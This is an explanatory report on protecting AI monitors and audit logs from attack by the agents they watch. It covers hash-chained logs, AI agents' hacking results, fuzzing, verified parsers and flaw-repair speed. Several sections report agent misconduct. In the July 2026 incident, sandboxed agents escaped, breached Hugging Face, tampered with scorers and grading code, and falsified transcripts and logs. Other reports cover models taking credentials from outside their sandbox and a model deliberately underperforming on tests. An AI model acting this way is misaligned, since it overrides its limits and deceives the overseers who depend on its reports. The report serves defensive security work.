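Somebody also has to check the log, because tampering otherwise goes undetected, as Crosby and Wallach point out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They reduced the work of checking by arranging the hashes in a tree. The logger hashes the records, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash covers the whole log. To check one record, an auditor needs only about one other hash from each level of the tree. For a log of 80 million records, which needs 27 levels, their prototype produced a 3-kilobyte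 proof, compared with about 800 megabytes for an ordinary hash chain. A tree is most useful if outside auditors want to check individual records, since a laboratory that checks its own log can recalculate the whole chain.

### What survives when an attacker takes over the logging machine

If a connection fails, new records wait on the logging machine, where an attacker might reach them. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, presents a way to protect these records. The journal version is *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999).

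The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, A_0. For each record, the logging machine uses its current key to calculate a tag for the latest hash in the chain. Nobody can produce a valid tag without that key. The logging machine then replaces the key with the key's hash, A_(j+1) = H(A_j), and erases the old key. The trusted machine keeps A_0, so it can recalculate every key and check every tag.

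Suppose an attacker takes over just after record 5, when the logging machine holds only A_6. The attacker can calculate all the later keys and forge records from record 6 onwards. Changing record 3 undetected would require A_3, and nobody has a practical way to recover it from A_6 by running the hash function backwards. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each record with a key derived from the same sequence, so the attacker can't read the earlier records either. If the attacker had taken over before the machine erased A_5, they could forge record 5 too.

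Investigators can trust records made before a break-in but not those made after it, and they need other evidence to determine when it happened. After an intrusion like the one at Barracuda, they might have to discard seven months of records.

This method cannot prevent deletion. Schneier and Kelsey note that prevention takes a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Their scheme only reveals deletions, and only once the logging machine has contacted the trusted one. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik found that if an attacker removes the last few records, the trusted machine can't detect the loss unless it has the expected record count. The attacker can't add valid records in their place, because the logging machine has erased the keys. But if the log records only occasional events, it might look as if nothing had happened since the last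 remaining record.

Ma and Tsudik's solution is to combine all the tags into one running tag and erase the individual ones. An attacker who removes the last record can't work out what the running tag was before that record was added. A laboratory could also have its logger write a record every minute, even when nothing has happened, so that a gap in the log would be suspicious. This would add only 1,440 short records a day, a trivial load for a server, although Ma and Tsudik object that logging at a fixed rate wastes a machine's capacity.

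Schneier and Kelsey intended their scheme for machines without a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine. When there is such a connection, they recommend sending each record to the trusted machine as the logger creates it. Most AI laboratories have such connections, so they would need the changing keys mainly to protect records during outages.

### Events that nobody recorded

A hash chain protects only the records that reach it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents and states that completeness is not one of its goals. If the agent's software never reports an action, the action will be missing from the log even though the chain is intact.

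A second record from an independent source can reveal the gap. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case, similar to one a law firm might face, in which an agent emails documents to outsiders.

Under the firm's policy, a person must use an authorization server to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, and the mail gateway's log shows the delivery. But the authorization server's log is complete for that period and contains no approval, so the email broke the policy. For another email, the authorization server's log for the relevant hour is lost, so an auditor cannot tell whether anyone approved it.

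The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, with the first of these duties applying from December 2027. Zhao points out that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. A laboratory has to choose those records in advance and arrange for separate programs to write them. The reviewer's screen can then show which program wrote each record, so reviewers don't mistake an approval in the agent's own log for one from the authorization server.

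## Whether AI agents can find these flaws before defenders fix them

People found nearly all the flaws described so far. An AI agent would need the skill to find a flaw, a chance to reach the software that contains it, and an inclination to try before it could use the flaw against its own monitor. Tests and incidents in 2026 produced evidence on all three, though any single one rarely produced evidence on more than one.

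### A hardened network broken in 15 hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its latest result on their hacking skill on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without human help.

The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed its design. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for a model to find, and it followed many of the practices that security advisers recommend. Each model started on a computer attached to the network, with no password for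 the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows machines.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier networks.

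Several of AISI's conditions favoured the attacker. The models ran without their usual safeguards. Each computer had automatic security software, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions. The network's patches dated from before September, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones. But AISI thought the models could have done better with a bigger budget or a human guide.

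For an AI laboratory, the most important of these conditions is that nobody responded. The median run took 15.4 hours, while OpenAI gives its staff about half an hour to rule out a very serious alert before they pause the work. An agent there would therefore have to avoid triggering such an alert for most of the attack.

Taking over a network is also a different task from finding a flaw in a parser. CyberGym, a benchmark built from past flaws in open-source software, is closer to the parser task. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that models found under 20% of CyberGym's flaws at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

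The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on shorter tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At simulated network attacks, Astra averaged 100% and Sol 94%. Gaps of that size can determine whether a long attack succeeds. A model that completed each step 94% of the time would finish only 29% of attacks that required 20 steps in a row with no retries. This may partly explain why Sol never solved Zero Energy.

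Two of Irregular's other findings are more reassuring. Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, and it scored 52% on evasion tasks, almost the same as Sol's 51%. However, AISI also called its network hardened, and that network was breached every time. "Hardened" evidently covers a wide range of defences, and neither test shows where a particular monitor would be in that range.

### What agents reached in July 2026

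Every monitor gives an agent some opportunity to attack it, because it reads whatever the agent submits. How far the agent can get depends on what else it can reach. In July 2026, OpenAI misjudged what its agents could reach. It was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in sandboxes meant to cut them off from the internet, and had disabled certain safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a shared store of software packages and then broke into Hugging Face.

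Agents had already used the same package store to exchange messages in May, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. It is easy to overlook that a package store connects sandboxes that are meant to be separate. A monitor's collector and log store connect them in a similar way.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems.

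OpenAI let three investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool or tamper with it.

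Some agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, reports that agents deliberately substituted false command results in more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those examined. The examples the investigators saw were tests of this substitution that a reader would easily notice. Agents changed some logs they could access, but the investigators did not see them alter the source from which OpenAI produced the transcripts. Much of the evidence survived because that source was kept out of the agents' reach.

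Agents went further on 19 July. By OpenAI's account, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, five of them ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. This comes close to an attack on a monitor, because scorers and monitors both read an agent's work and return a verdict. But the account does not describe an agent taking over a parser through a file it had submitted.

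OpenAI concluded that the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues could not test that conclusion, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. Even if OpenAI is right, the guardrails could still miss a single malformed archive, which is harder to detect than hundreds of agents attacking another company.

Like OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta misjudged what their models could reach, and their models also got into real systems during security tests over the summer. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), most of the break-ins by the four companies' models relied on basic means such as exposed passwords. Anthropic traced three of its incidents to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. Even a laboratory with a well-hardened parser could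 therefore lose its monitor to an exposed password.

### How often models cross a boundary

The agents in July were trying to score well, and the investigators found that they seldom seemed motivated to deceive people. Anthropic attributed its own incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. An agent that isn't hostile to oversight could attack a monitor for the same reasons if the monitor kept it from finishing its task.

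To measure how often its models cross a boundary when they can, Anthropic placed them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

The improvement is large, but even the lowest rate could produce regular incidents at a laboratory's scale. If agents completed 100,000 tasks a day and one in a thousand offered an opening like those in the test, they would encounter 100 openings a day. They would use about three of them at the lowest rate and 39 at the highest. Models may use openings in real tasks more or less often than they did in Anthropic's scenarios. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic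 acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real work harder to predict.

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's broader argument that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than published evidence suggested. A safety case that depends on limited capabilities needs new evidence for every new model, and the Zero Energy results came only a few weeks after the review.

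None of this evidence shows how often an agent could crash, deceive or take over a deployed monitor by exploiting the way it reads files. AISI's models attacked a network that nobody was defending, OpenAI's agents ran with some safeguards off, Anthropic counted uses of outside files and credentials, and METR assessed a written argument. But given these results, it is unsafe to assume that a flaw will stay hidden because an expert would need weeks to find it. A builder therefore needs to know how quickly a laboratory can find and repair the flaws in its own monitor.

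### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is usually the lowest-effort way to start. A modern fuzzer takes a few valid files, changes some of their bytes and runs the parser on the results. Extra code in the parser records which parts have run. When a changed file reaches a new part, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further, so it gradually reaches deeper into the program. Other checks stop the parser as soon as it accesses memory outside its limits, even if that would not have caused a crash.

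OSS-Fuzz is Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Google says that by May 2025 the service had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects. One was in ClamAV, a widely used open-source virus scanner. A hostile file could have crashed the scanner through a flaw in its parser for OLE2, the disk-like container that older PowerPoint files use. ClamAV's developers fixed the flaw in January 2025.

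A fuzzer that makes random changes is slow to get past a parser's check for an exact value. If a parser ignores every file that lacks a particular four-byte number, random guessing would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average, or five days at 10,000 attempts a second. An eight-byte number would take about 58 million years at the same rate. Programmers avoid this problem by giving the fuzzer valid examples or by turning off the check during tests. A language model can sometimes read the code and supply the value, which helps attackers as well as defenders.

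Somebody also has to write a small test program for each part of the parser, or the fuzzer never reaches that part. In 2024 Google used language models to write more of these programs and found 26 new flaws. One had probably been in OpenSSL for two decades, even though the library had already been fuzzed for years.

Ordinary fuzzing looks for crashes and memory errors, so it would probably have missed the Barracuda and Log4j flaws, which let an attacker run commands or code without crashing anything.

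### Memory-safe languages and proved parsers

A memory-safe language prevents most of the memory errors that fuzzing would otherwise have to find one at a time. Google has unusually good data on the difference because Android contains both Rust, which is memory-safe, and a great deal of C and C++. In *Rust in Android* (2025), Jeff Vander Stoep reported one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. Researchers have had longer to search the C and C++ code, which makes Rust look somewhat better than it is, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

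Rust did not slow Android's programmers down either. They reversed larger Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and reviews of Rust changes took 25% less time. Problems arise mainly where Rust code meets older code. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in marked sections, which they often need to do when they call C libraries or handle memory directly. The one potential vulnerability was in an image decoder, the sort of code a monitor's developers would reuse, and Google fixed it before release.

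A formally verified parser gives a stronger guarantee. A programmer writes a precise description of the format, and a tool generates the parser and a computer-checked mathematical proof that the parser follows the description. Microsoft's EverParse, the best-known tool of this kind, proves that the parser never reads outside the message and accepts exactly the messages the description allows. The proof covers every possible input, whereas a fuzzer can only try some.

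*Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy et al., 2022) describes the use of such parsers in the Windows kernel. They replaced Microsoft's handwritten parsers for nearly 100 kinds of message in four protocols, mostly in the software that connects virtual machines to a network. In that software, the host has to read messages from a virtual machine that an attacker may control. A monitor's host faces the same risk when it reads the simple copy sent by a disposable machine.

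Writing the description takes the most work. It is practical for a log record with four fields but a huge task for PDF, because PDF programs often differ in which files they accept as valid. The proof also cannot show that the description allows too much, as the TAR format's rules for file names did for Barracuda's gateway.

A monitor's builder can therefore use different methods for different parts of the monitor. The parsers closest to the log store and the dispatcher read formats that the laboratory designs itself, so they are good candidates for proof. New unpackers can be written in a memory-safe language. Fuzzing is most useful for the old C libraries that nobody has time to rewrite. Those libraries should run in a sandbox even if they are fuzzed.

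### A backlog of known flaws

AI has made flaws much easier to find, and large organisations have responded by fixing them at record rates. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credited language models for the volume. Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand in a single month, according to the head of the NCSC, quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

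Smaller projects have struggled more. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use its Mythos models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself, reports what it finds to their maintainers, and keeps a public ledger. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, found that the ledger's total grew by nearly 12,000 between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

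The totals need some care, because most of the findings never reached a maintainer. The figures below are for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates produced by a model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people outside Anthropic | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers and not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

*Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the numbers of candidates reviewed and confirmed, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the number still open. About 4% of the findings reported to maintainers were marked fixed. The 217 fixes are only about 0.6% of all 37,966 candidates, but that total includes candidates that maintainers had not been told about and so could hardly have fixed.

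Even 4% probably understates the share of flaws fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), published on 30 November, gives 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. The ledger had already listed 5,087 disclosed flaws on 2 November, so some of the difference may come from how Anthropic counts fixes rather than a month of repairs. VulnCheck's tracking linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger marked as fixed. The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). But on any of these counts, most of the flaws reported to open-source projects remained unfixed.

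Human review is a bottleneck both for those who find flaws and for those who fix them. In October Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000. It then launched a scanning service that sends findings, without human review, directly to projects that ask for them. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received this way, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. VulnCheck takes this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are valid, but that rate covers findings that people had reviewed. The curl figures are a better guide to what a laboratory would get if it used a model to look for flaws in its own monitor and read the raw output.

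While reports wait, other people find the same flaws. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that the rate of rediscovery is rising. From January 2027, the company will give maintainers 30 days before it publishes a serious flaw and 45 days before it publishes any other flaw, instead of 90. It expects some repairs to take longer, such as those that require changing a published standard.

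So far, attackers have made little use of newly found flaws. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none exploited new weaknesses. Criminals can choose among thousands of organisations and attack whichever has left an old flaw unfixed. An agent that wants to get past one particular monitor can't switch to an easier target, so the monitor's owner can take little reassurance from how rarely new flaws are attacked.

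### Search speed and repair speed

A simple model shows how finding and repairing flaws interact. Suppose that a parser has one serious flaw, that an agent looking for it would take 300 days on average to find it, and that the laboratory would take either 30 days or 3. Once the laboratory finds the flaw, it needs *T* days to repair it. If each side is equally likely to succeed on any day, the chance that the agent finds the flaw before the repair is

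a/(a + d) + d/(a + d) × (1 − e^(−aT)),

where *a* is the agent's daily rate of discovery, 1/300, and *d* is the laboratory's, 1/30 or 1/3. The fraction a/(a + d) is the chance that the agent finds the flaw first. The rest is the chance that the laboratory finds it first but the agent catches up before the repair is finished.

| Time to repair | Laboratory finds it in 30 days on average | Laboratory finds it in 3 days on average |
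| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 33% | 27% |
| 30 days | 18% | 10% |
| 2 days | 10% | 1.6% |

If defenders take 90 days to repair a flaw, searching ten times as fast barely reduces the risk, because the agent can keep looking while the flaw waits to be fixed. If repairs take two days, the same improvement cuts the risk by a factor of six. A laboratory should therefore organise its repairs before it buys a better flaw-finding model.

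The invented rates matter less than the number of flaws. If the parser had ten such flaws and the laboratory needed 30 days to find each one, the agent would have a 64% chance of finding at least one before it was fixed, even if repairs took only two days. Removing an unnecessary decoder eliminates its flaws without anyone having to find them.

### Whether one owner can repair faster

A monitor should be easier to fix than most public software, because one laboratory runs every copy and can stop the agents while it makes the repair. If the parser for a format has a serious flaw, the laboratory can also stop accepting that format for a few days.

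Some evidence supports this. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and could confirm 629 patches in other people's open-source software. The two figures are not directly comparable, because EconoTimes does not say how many internal issues were found or how long the repairs took, and an internal issue may be only a wrong setting. But a company can act on its own systems without waiting for someone else. Barracuda, for example, protected its own appliances from the flaw in the spreadsheet library eight days before the library's maintainers released a fix.

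Barracuda's case also shows why calling a monitor "small" can be misleading. A monitor might contain 5,000 lines that the laboratory wrote and half a million lines from borrowed libraries, so 99% of its code would depend on the same maintainers who are struggling with the backlog. The laboratory can repair its own copy of a library, but it must then reapply the repair to each new version. If it stops updating instead, it repeats Symantec's mistake with outdated libraries. Prompt updates also matter because a public patch shows where the old flaw was to anyone who reads it, including an agent that can browse the web.

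A private monitor also gets less scrutiny, and a laboratory can't quickly repair flaws that nobody reports. Outside researchers found the flaws in FireEye's and Symantec's products, and OSS-Fuzz found the one in ClamAV. Outsiders won't find flaws in a monitor they have never seen, so the laboratory has to pay its own staff or outside contractors to look for them.

Releasing a fix quickly is also risky, as CrowdStrike's update showed. A two-day repair has to include time to test the new version on stored originals and then on a small share of agents. A laboratory that already has these tests can realistically do this, but a team that has to build them during an emergency will be tempted to skip them.

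The laboratory will probably use AI models for much of the search, and it has to choose them carefully. A copy of the monitored agent would be useful for finding flaws in the monitor because it knows where the agent is likely to look. But if the model is untrustworthy, the copy may not report the best flaw it finds, and GPT-6 Astra has already shown that it can deliberately underperform on tests without detection. The search also gives the copy access to the monitor's code and a list of its weak points, so the laboratory must keep the notes and results from the search away from the working agents.

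The laboratory can check whether the copy is honest by planting a few known flaws in a test version of the monitor and counting how many the copy reports. A model that can tell which flaws were planted could report only those, so the laboratory should also have a different company's model search the same code. It should run fuzzers as well, since they don't selectively withhold what they find.
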